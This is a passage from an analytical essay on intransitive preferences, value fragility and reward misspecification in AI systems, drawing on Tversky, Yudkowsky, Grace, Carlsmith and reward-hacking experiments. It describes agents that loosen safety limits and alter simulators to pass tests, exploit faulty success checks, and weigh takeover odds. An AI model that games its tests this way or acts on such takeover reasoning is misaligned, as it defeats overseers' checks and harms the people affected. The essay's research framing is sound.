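An agent with such preferences never prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, because it prefers one option to another only when the first has higher utility by more than δ, and utility cannot fall at every step of a cycle. But it would not object to exchanging the first cup for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last. If the first cup's utility is 1 higher than the last's, each exchange lowers utility by 0.0025, which is below a threshold of 0.01.

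It is hard to say where negligible values begin. The Adrian Piper Research Archive Foundation Berlin's *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* considers an agent, Inez, who has an option worth 0.000000000001 to her. If an option worth nothing isn't a live option, it is hard to see why this one should be. But values are continuous down to zero, so this reasoning leads to a sorites paradox, like the argument that removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something that isn't a heap.

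Things get worse if the agent ignores one difference and then decides by another. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) describes an employer who cares much more about applicants' intelligence than their experience, but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ if the difference is more than 3 points, and otherwise the one with more experience. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder.

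Ignoring small differences can produce a cycle of preferences. Suppose a tenant prefers the larger of two flats, but takes the cheaper one if their sizes differ by less than 100 square feet.

| Flat | Floor space (sq ft) | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| P | 900 | $900 |
| Q | 980 | $950 |
| R | 1,060 | $1,000 |

P and Q differ by 80 square feet, so the tenant prefers P, which is cheaper. For the same reason the tenant prefers Q to R. But R is 160 square feet larger than P, so the tenant prefers R to P. If the tenant starts in R and will pay $1 for each move to a preferred flat, an agent can charge for moves to Q, to P and back to R. The tenant is then in the original flat and $3 poorer, and the agent can start again. Economists call someone in this position a money pump.

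A landlord could also repeatedly offer 80 square feet less for $50 less. After twelve such moves from R, the tenant is paying $400 for 100 square feet, having ignored the loss of space each time. Following their rule, the tenant would have refused that exchange if the landlord had proposed it in one step.

The cycle arises because the tenant ignores floor space in some comparisons and counts it in others. A constant weight on space, whether zero or positive, doesn't create a cycle. A tenant who never cares about space prefers P to Q, Q to R and P to R. Moving from P to Q, or from Q to R, adds 80 square feet for $50, or 62.5 cents per square foot. A tenant who values a square foot at more than that ranks R first and P last, and one who values it at less ranks P first and R last. Telling an agent to disregard a preference "whenever the difference is negligible" is therefore more troublesome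 than deleting the preference.

Tversky proves a more general result about agents that compare two options by taking the difference on each attribute, applying an increasing function to each difference and adding the results. With three or more attributes, such an agent's preferences are certain to be transitive only if all the functions are linear, so that each attribute has a constant weight. An agent that discounts small differences without ignoring them completely can therefore also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

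### Tversky's experiments

Tversky looked for people who choose in this way. He used five gambles, each offering a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the probability only as a black sector on a disc, so a difference of 1/24 in probability was easy to ignore. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the higher probability of winning when comparing a and e.

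Eight of 18 Harvard undergraduates did this in a preliminary session and came back for the main experiment. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. The first participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but a over e only 15 per cent. Six of the eight showed some intransitivity, and it was significant for five by Tversky's statistical test. One participant said he chose the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

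Each concession is small, but together they cost 37 cents of expected value, a fifth of what e is worth. Moving from e to d costs 6 cents, and the further moves to c, b and a cost 8, 11 and 12 cents. When Tversky doubled the steps in probability for another group of students, 6 out of 36 showed the circular pattern in a short session, compared with 13 out of 36 for the original gambles.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and tailored the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. The students' choices were intransitive in about 31 per cent of the triples of applicants. The expected rate was 20 per cent if their underlying preferences were transitive and 30 per cent if they followed his rule.

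Researchers still dispute these results. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in Tversky's test. Their corrected test rejected transitivity for only one of the eight participants in the main gambling experiment, though more accurate methods raise this to three. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober) argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. But Ranyard and colleagues also report Bayesian analyses of four replications, which found strong evidence against one standard form of transitivity for more than a fifth of participants.

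Even when people's choices are intransitive, they may not be ignoring small differences completely. In Ranyard and colleagues' reanalysis, a model that weighs all the differences fitted about 20 per cent of participants significantly better than one with a threshold. Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose risky choices were compatible with any lexicographic semiorder. So the experiments are weak evidence about how common the tenant's rule is. But the cycle among the flats follows arithmetically from the rule, so an agent programmed with the rule would choose in a cycle whether or not people do.

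### Imperceptible effects

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an effect can count against an action even if it is too small for anyone to perceive. He imagines a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference to the victim, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

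Parfit finds it absurd that the change of method would have made every torturer innocent, which would follow if imperceptible effects didn't count. He concludes that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people, even if none of them could ever notice those effects. He also concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

One reply is that the puzzle disappears once we measure the total loss instead of judging each step separately. Let the full pain be 1 for each victim. A thousand turns produce it, so each turn adds 0.001 on average, whether the victim notices or not. The turns cannot all add exactly zero, because together they cause severe pain. A torturer who presses the button once adds 0.001 to the pain of each of a thousand people, for a total of 1, the same as torturing one person by the old method.

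The reply assumes that pain has a magnitude that can rise without the victim noticing. Someone who thinks pain is worse only when it feels worse may reject this, but must then explain how the victim's last state came to be worse than the first. For an agent with a utility function, the assumption holds automatically, because the function assigns every outcome a number, and the differences between successive outcomes in any sequence add up to the difference between the first and the last. An error arises only when the agent or its designer rounds the small differences down to zero.

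Tversky gives an example of a car buyer who ignores several small price differences but objects to their total. The man intends to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. A radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem negligible too. He ends up with every accessory and a price of $2,593, then realizes that he isn't willing to pay $504 for all of them and would rather have the simple car. He can correct the mistake by comparing the last option with the first, provided he remembers the first and can still go back to it. Tversky notes that in many real decisions the rejected options are no longer available, so people don't discover that their choices were inconsistent.

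Tversky doubts that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. Weighing every attribute takes effort, and a rule that ignores small differences may come very close to a person's true preferences in most situations. But anyone who relies on such a rule assumes that the world isn't designed to exploit it, as his experiments were.

The same assumption matters when a designer drops a preference for good. With random pairs of designs and w = 0.01, the average loss was about 0.0000083 per choice. If deleting floor space from the utility function saves the designer 0.0001 of effort once, the losses cancel that saving after about 12 choices and reach about 8.3 after a million. If a seller can make every choice a near-tie in which the agent gives up the full range of floor space for almost nothing, the losses reach nearly 10,000 after a million choices.

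## Whether human values tolerate small errors

Losses from omitted rooms and repeated choices add up because the utility functions in those examples are sums. In a sum, losing one component lowers the total by at most that component's share. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the value of a whole future is more like a product, in which a single missing component can eliminate all the value.

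### Sums and products

Let f be a minor attribute and x everything else that matters, each between 0 and 1. A sum and a product can both give f a weight of 0.01, though in the product the weight is an exponent:

S = 0.99x + 0.01f

P = x^0.99 · f^0.01

With x held at 1, they compare as follows.

| f | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.955 |
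| 0.000001 | 0.990 | 0.871 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 0.990 | 0.501 |
| 0 | 0.990 | 0 |

The product tolerates a shortage of f surprisingly well, keeping half its value when f falls to 10⁻³⁰. But the product is zero when f is exactly zero, and would be even if the exponent on f were a trillionth.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, 0.99 log x + 0.01 log f. But log f falls without limit as f approaches zero, so the minor attribute has an infinite range and the bound w·R no longer limits the regret.

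Suppose an agent divides a budget of 1 between x and f, and gives f an exponent of v and x an exponent of 1 − v. It maximizes (1 − v) log(1 − f) + v log f, whose slope is zero at f = v, so it spends a share v of the budget on f. If the true exponent is 0.01, the results are:

| Weight the agent gives f | True utility | Loss compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.922 | 2.4% |
| 0.02 | 0.943 | 0.3% |
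| 0.01 | 0.946 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.932 | 1.4% |
| 0.000001 | 0.871 | 7.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A designer who makes the weight ten times too small loses 1.4 per cent, but one who deletes the preference loses everything. The size of an error in the weight is a poor guide to the loss, since raising the weight by 0.01 loses 0.3 per cent and lowering it by 0.01 loses 100 per cent. If something else kept f from falling below 0.001, however, deleting the preference would lose only 1.4 per cent.

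### One missing component

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not real discoveries, lovers and friends, and so live in a simulation of success. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks any of these omissions would make the future worthless, but he doesn't claim this about every possible omission.

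Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not acquire boredom. He says that the usefulness of trying new things justifies only a limited amount of exploration, and that most possible maximizers would explore efficiently and then spend most of their time on the best thing they had found.

Boredom could easily look like a minor preference. Suppose that the best experience is worth 1 the first time and loses 1 per cent of its value with each repetition. The alternative is a different experience every time, each worth 0.9. A mind with time for ten experiences gets 9.56 from repetition and 9 from variety, so leaving out boredom doesn't change its choice. With time for 10,000, variety is worth 9,000 and repetition only 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … never exceeds 100. A mind without boredom values the repetitions at 10,000, so it chooses them and loses about 99 per cent of the value it could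 have had. The loss is this large, even though the total is a sum of the experiences' values rather than a product, because the effect of leaving out boredom grows with the time available.

Yudkowsky considers his three examples important, though. *In Praise of Boredom* puts sympathy, boredom and consciousness at the top of a short list of qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these few qualities. If so, many other human preferences, presumably including a taste for floor space, could be missing without ruining everything.

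In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest treating the value of the future as the product of many factors, and consider mistakes that could ruin it even in a world that everyone approves of. If ten equally important factors are each at 0.9, their product is 0.35, while their average is 0.9. *Is eutopia the default outcome?*, a summary by Moorhouse and MacAskill's research organisation, Forethought, lists both views on infinite value and how people reflect on their values among the things that future decision-makers could get wrong. It concludes that doing badly on any one factor is enough to lose most of the value.

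That conclusion is plausible for large moral questions, but it doesn't apply to minor preferences. A factor that falls to 0.1 cuts the product by 90 per cent if its exponent is 1, but by only 2.3 per cent if its exponent is 0.01. A minor factor has to fall almost to zero before the product differs much from the sum. Someone who wants to keep a minor preference on these grounds therefore needs a reason to think that the agent would eliminate the attribute completely, and that this would be a disaster.

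People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them.

### Why a stronger search could make small errors matter

Fragility may extend to errors other than deletion. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's claim that if someone began to alter an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly. The closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that Carlsmith has seen is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

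A proxy utility function may closely match the true one on a limited set of options. A more powerful agent searches a much larger set, which may include options on which the two functions disagree. If the option with the highest proxy score is one of these, its score doesn't help predict its true utility, and the best estimate is the average true utility across all options.

Suppose true utility never exceeds 1, and a proxy is right about all options except one in a million, which it scores at 2 regardless of their true utility. An agent that compares 100 random options has a 0.01 per cent chance of meeting such an option. An agent that compares 10 million will almost certainly meet one and choose it. If a random future is nearly worthless, as Yudkowsky believes, the future this agent chooses will be nearly worthless too.

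Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because its supporters still have to explain when and why the two functions diverge. If a dropped preference can never contribute more than 0.01, the regret bound holds however many options the agent searches. A stronger search makes the omission dangerous only if it reaches options where the missing term is large, as in the factory example.

In *Value fragility and AI takeover*, Carlsmith (2024) identifies value systems to which the fragility argument doesn't apply. Someone who mainly wants to avoid suffering might be fairly content with a universe of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. An agent that cares somewhat about how things go by another agent's standards may leave that agent a good deal of value, even if its other goals are quite different. Carlsmith also doubts that paperclips are a good model of a slight error. An AI with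 a somewhat distorted idea of helpfulness and honesty might behave much like one with the right idea unless it searched among very unusual options.

### Missing noses

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences in utility functions may not be catastrophic. Her first reason is that human values are a region rather than a point, since people would probably still differ after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. A future run by an AI with values inside this region would, on average, be no worse for a given person than one run by other humans. Grace allows that this could still be a huge loss for someone whose own values would produce a far better future and who had expected to control a small part of it.

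Incentives can extend the region further. Most of the time, even particularly evil people do little harm because it isn't in their interest. Grace expects incentives to work less well on more capable beings, but not to fail entirely.

Grace calls the distance between an AI's values and human values d. Training on a limited number of examples leaves some error, but more data makes d smaller. People also seem to learn their values partly from examples, so their values may differ from one another's by a similar amount. But Grace says training might produce an AI that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values. Its real values could then be almost anything, and d would be unacceptably large.

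She also can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic. An AI might have a slightly different concept of justice, or give satisfaction a little more weight relative to joy, but neither seems to her like it would destroy everything worthwhile.

Grace replies to *Value is Fragile* that its examples all set a component of human values to zero. A face without a nose doesn't look like a normal face, but machine-learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose, though a child drawing from memory might. Similarly, a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, but Grace doubts that a system trained on a lot of human behaviour would make that kind of mistake.

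A weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces typical faces, whereas an agent that maximizes a utility function looks for the option with the highest score, which may be very atypical. A system that recognizes faces well might still give its highest score to an image that no person would call a face. Good-looking samples don't rule out this kind of error, and neither does a low average error like that of the factory's proxy.

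Grace's argument also doesn't support deliberately deleting a small preference. A designer who sets a weight to zero deliberately makes the kind of error that Grace concedes could be serious. In the budget example, Grace and Yudkowsky would both be right, because a weight of 0.001 instead of 0.01 hardly matters, as she argues, while a weight of zero ruins the outcome, as he argues.

### Weights that stay away from zero

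Stuart Armstrong, who proposed compensating an agent for being shut down, takes a position between these two. He considers an AI that maximizes

U = q·(satisfaction of people's preferences) + (1 − q)·(people's pleasure)

At q = 0.05, people are generally happy and get what they want when it doesn't make them unhappy. At q = 0.95, they get almost anything they want unless it would make them very miserable. These futures could differ enormously, but Armstrong considers both adequate, and he thinks few people would risk the survival of the universe to change q within this range. Moving q to 0 would be a disaster, because people's wishes would no longer count. Moving it to 1 might also be a disaster, since people can choose things that leave them permanently miserable.

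Armstrong admits that he has only an informal answer to why 5 per cent should be far enough from zero. He thinks people's preferences are partly undefined and contradictory, so q has no true value. He also thinks people mind losing something they care about much more than they welcome a gain. On this view, the most important thing is that every preference has some influence on the future.

But a positive weight doesn't guarantee this influence. Suppose an agent with q = 0.05 divides a budget of 1 between preferences and pleasure. If each is worth what the agent spends on it, a unit spent on pleasure adds 0.95 and a unit spent on preferences adds 0.05, so the agent spends everything on pleasure, just as it would with q = 0. If value rises with the square root of spending, preferences get 0.28 per cent of the budget. If it rises with the logarithm, they get 5 per cent. Armstrong's view holds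 only if returns diminish quickly enough or the two components are combined differently. He suggests a smooth version of the minimum, in which the total depends mainly on whichever component has the lowest value.

### Would people be a danger to one another?

The argument from stronger search isn't specific to AI, and in *An even deeper atheism* Carlsmith asks whether it also applies between humans. Some of his friends would approve of a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or of perfect experiences inside a simulation. If Yudkowsky's examples are right, any of these friends would destroy everything of value if given control of the future, and to Carlsmith they would be like an AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

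Moral theories show the same pattern. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want to minimize suffering. They agree about most ordinary decisions, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it. Carlsmith also cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city center and end in opposite suburbs. Even two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might each regard the other's ideal universe as a waste.

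Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the strong and convenient hypothesis that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than paperclips. If he is right, the argument from stronger search fails for differences as large as those between people, and anyone who applies it to AI has to explain why an AI's differences would be worse. The explanation might be that humans share bodies, genes and upbringing, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has shown these similarities to be enough.

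We can't tell from history whether human values tolerate small errors, because no one has ever had enough power to test it. Carlsmith thinks people live together partly because of checks and balances, which spare them from finding out what others would do with unlimited power. He adds that a balance of power among AIs wouldn't help humans much if none of the AIs cared about humans.

Fragility also affects what an AI would risk to gain power. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to it, a failed one 0, and a world run by humans h. If it has no scruples about the methods, it attempts a takeover when its chance of success exceeds h. If the AI's values tolerate small differences, h might be 0.99, and it would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of success. If they are fragile, h might be 0.01, and a 2 per cent chance would be enough. Carlsmith observes that when a takeover is easy enough,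 even an AI that gets 99 per cent of what it wants from a human-run world has a reason to take the remaining 1 per cent.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

The most detailed recent case for fragility is a set of theorems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward. The proxy is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes and ignores the actions that led to them.

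Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best average result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the best average result of a fully informed agent whose reward function contains no information about what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with such a reward function might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. In the situations they consider, the second baseline is near zero and far below the first. They set a safety threshold between the two and count an average result below it as catastrophic.

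Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer who noticed this flaw could correct it, but they argue that there are too many possible flaws to rule out in advance.

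Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's true reward that a safe proxy must contain. In their simplest case, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let s be the probability that a random outcome is safe, p the probability that the agent can bring about any particular outcome, and T the required chance of ending in a safe one. The proxy then needs at least this many bits:

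(1/p) · [T·log₂(T/s) + (1 − T)·log₂((1 − T)/(1 − s))]

The bracketed part grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the agent can reach only one in a million, the designer has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes before one is likely to be reachable.

With T = 0.5, s = 0.001 and p = 0.000001, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easily manageable. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of these descriptions. With the same T and p, the minimum reaches a million terabytes only if safe outcomes are rarer than one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion.

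Such rarity is possible if an outcome is a complete record of everything the agent will observe, since almost all possible records are meaningless noise. But a short rule against noise would exclude nearly all of these records. The theorem doesn't allow for such a rule because it assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about any other. Someone who thinks human values tolerate small errors would reject this assumption first. Grace's whole argument is that machine-learning systems can learn a concept from examples and apply it to new cases.

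Marklund and colleagues recognize the limitation and prove a second theorem, in which all outcomes in the same group have the same reward. The factor 1/p then depends on how easily the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that grouping may not help, because similar outcomes may all be attainable or all be out of reach. An optimist might answer that "people are alive, free and well" describes an enormous group, and that a capable agent could bring about some version of it in most environments. If p were 0.5 and s still 0.001, the minimum would be 8 bits.

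The theorems also assume that what the designer values is independent of what the agent can attain. People learned to value things in a world where they could attain many of them, so someone who thinks human values tolerate small errors could reject this assumption too. The designer also has to finalize the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues agree that an agent that kept learning what people want while it acted would need less information at the start, but they leave the question of when this would prevent a catastrophe to future work.

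Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorems don't imply that a small omission is catastrophic. A proxy that omits only one minor term already contains a great deal of information about the true reward. The theorems concern how hard it is to specify a proxy that good, not how much harm its remaining error does.

### Limiting the agent

Carlsmith accepts in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that even minor flaws can be a problem in an AI that optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes. His reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that developers don't need to build an AI of that kind. Marklund and colleagues reach a compatible result, which they call Goldilocks' law. They start from a set of policies that look equally good in advance and choose among them at random, with probabilities that maximize

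λ·(expected proxy reward) − (distance from the original probabilities)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to simply maximizing it. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λ × proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

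An invented example has 1,000 policies. Of these, 600 achieve nothing and have proxy and true rewards of 0. Another 399 are useful, with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.5. The last policy exploits a flaw in the proxy and has a proxy reward of 3 but a true reward of −1.

| λ | Chance of the policy that exploits the flaw | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.31 |
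| 2 | 10.2% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 48.5% | −0.25 |
| 5 | 98.2% | −0.97 |

Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the proxy may contain, some proxy and some positive λ give a better average result than the first baseline. This requires only that the policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true reward. The improvement may be very small, and a designer can't use the theorem to decide how far to raise λ. In the example, an agent with λ = 2 does better than one that ignores the proxy, but raising λ to 3 makes the average result worse than doing nothing.

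## What training experiments and deployed systems show

The 1,000 policies in that example are invented, like the buildings and the factory. They show what can happen as optimization pressure rises, but not how often real training turns a small flaw in an objective into a large loss. Researchers have studied such flaws in simulators and language models, but most of their experiments change a weight, substitute one measure for another or add a reward, and few only delete a term.

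### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in simulation to control self-driving cars among human drivers, set restrictions during a COVID epidemic, fly a plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and give insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. They wrote nine proxies for the true rewards, trained agents on each one and measured the true reward the agents earned. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

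| Setting | Flaw in the proxy | Fall in true reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | None |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Abrupt |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Abrupt |
| COVID | Weight on health too small | None |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Abrupt |
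| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | None |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | None |
| Diabetes | Medical risk instead of cost | Gradual |

Four of the proxies contain the right terms but give one of them too little weight, and only one of these four did harm as the networks grew. This somewhat supports Grace's view that slight errors in weights are usually tolerable. But the result depends on how one measures capability. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

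The abrupt falls occurred when a larger network learned a different kind of behaviour. When the proxy was average speed, smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there, while larger networks stopped the merging cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and all 21 travel at 20 metres per second if the ramp car merges. If it stops instead and the other 20 speed up to 22, the average rises to 20.95, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. Commuting time is distance divided by speed, so it grows without limit as speed approaches zero, just as crowding did in the factory.

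The closest example to a dropped preference is the COVID proxy that counts infections and the severity of social distancing but leaves out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But this meant strict rules when people could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues expected to cause unrest.

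If the true weight on political cost were 100 times smaller, the agent would behave the same way, but its better results on health and the economy might outweigh the unrest. Pan and colleagues varied the agent while keeping each proxy fixed, so their experiment shows the effect of capability but not how small a weight would have been safe to drop.

The diabetes proxy also leaves out the price of insulin. It measures medical risk, whereas the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who has little money. The larger networks used enough extra insulin to make their treatment more expensive overall. A designer might well ignore the price of insulin because a unit costs about $0.32 and an emergency visit costs $1,350, but about 4,200 units cost as much as one visit.

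In most cases, the proxy and the true reward were still clearly positively correlated after training, even when the agent was exploiting the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted agent. Each of their detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50.

Later work found the same link with capability in a harder game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an experiment by Klissarov and colleagues in which agents playing NetHack had to reach a character called the Oracle. One agent learned to take a hallucinogen that made an Oracle appear to be next to it, and the environment counted this as success. Earlier algorithms had not found the trick. The agent exploited a faulty test of success, so the case is only indirect evidence about small preferences.

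Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the environments that Pan and colleagues introduced. They attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging how small rewards add up. In their example, a racing agent loops through checkpoints forever instead of finishing. If a checkpoint is worth 0.01 and finishing is worth 1, looping earns more than finishing after 101 checkpoints. They also found that a proxy reward can lead to very poor behaviour yet need correcting in only a few places, so the size of the loss is a poor guide to how much of the proxy is wrong.

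### A correlation that breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose such proxies because the proxies work well for the ordinary behaviour they have in mind. Among human drivers, for example, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

"Correlated Proxies" defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is hackable if an agent that is optimal for it earns less in this way. This test is more lenient than that of Skalse and colleagues, which counts any case where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite order.

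Dropping floor space passes this test for designs A, E and F. If the base policy picks one of the three at random, its average utility is 0.789, and an agent that ignores floor space builds A, which has a utility of 0.802. The factory fails the test. If the base policy picks sizes evenly between s = 0.5 and s = 1, the correlation between output and true utility is above 0.9999. The base policy's average utility is 0.24, but an agent that maximizes output gets about −9.

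Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well an agent does by the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the distribution of the agent's states and actions differs from the base policy's. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and very large if the agent often does something the base policy rarely does.

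This gives a rule of thumb for a dropped preference. Suppose V and f vary independently and by equal amounts under the base policy. Then r = 1/√(1 + w²), and √(1 − r²) is approximately w when w is small. If the agent gains one standard deviation on the proxy, the formula guarantees some true gain as long as χ² is below about 1/w², which is 10,000 when w = 0.01. An agent reaches that value if it does only things that make up one part in 10,000 of the base policy's behaviour. With w = 0.1, one part in 100 is enough. The smaller the omitted preference, the further the agent can move from the base policy before the guarantee fails. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent that does things the base policy never does, such as building a factory with s = 0.001.

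Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five settings. Three are versions of the traffic, COVID and diabetes simulators, though in their diabetes version the proxy puts the cost of insulin first and the true reward is the patient's health. The fourth trains a language model on a small reward model and uses a larger one as the "true" reward. The last is a simple grid in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and diabetes.

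| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on changed actions | Penalty on changed states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

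The first penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's and the base policy's distributions over actions, and the second uses the χ² divergence between their distributions over the states they visit and the actions they take there. For a language model that gives a single answer to each prompt, states make no difference, so the two penalties differ only in which divergence they use.

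Agents trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy in every setting. With the second penalty, the traffic agent achieved 84 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the diabetes agent 86 per cent. The COVID agent, whose proxy leaves out political cost, achieved only 11 per cent. Another penalty in the same study raised this to 21 per cent. Staying close to the base policy prevented the collapse but gave the agent no information about the missing preference.

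In the diabetes simulator, the penalty on actions failed because small changes accumulated. An agent could give slightly less insulin at each step, and its actions would look normal while the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report results at the strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can measure only the proxy could not choose the strength this way.

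Language models trained on learned rewards show the same rise and fall. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true reward rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. The peak's location depended on the size of the reward model, the strength of the penalty and the amount of preference data.

### How training magnifies a small difference

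Reinforcement learning for language models commonly subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. This penalty partly determines how much a small difference in reward changes the trained model's behaviour. The solution is the same as that of Goldilocks' law with λ = 1/β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes from this relation that any advantage in reward outweighs the penalty when β is small enough.

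To illustrate the effect, suppose an untrained agent is equally likely to build design A or design F. Building F gives 0.004 more reward than building A if the reward includes floor space, and 0.003 less if it doesn't.

| β | Chance of F with floor space in the reward | Chance of F without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51.0% | 49.3% |
| 0.01 | 59.9% | 42.6% |
| 0.001 | 98.2% | 4.7% |

Dropping the preference hardly changes the agent's behaviour when β is 0.1, but almost reverses it when β is 0.001. In both cases, the loss in true utility can't exceed 0.004 per choice. So if a trained agent builds A almost every time, we can't infer that A is much better, or that the designer lost much by leaving floor space out.

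Reversing the direction of the divergence slows this effect but doesn't stop it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, with the reversed penalty, the best option receives at least a share 1 − ε of the probability whenever

(reward gap)/β ≥ (1 − starting share)/ε

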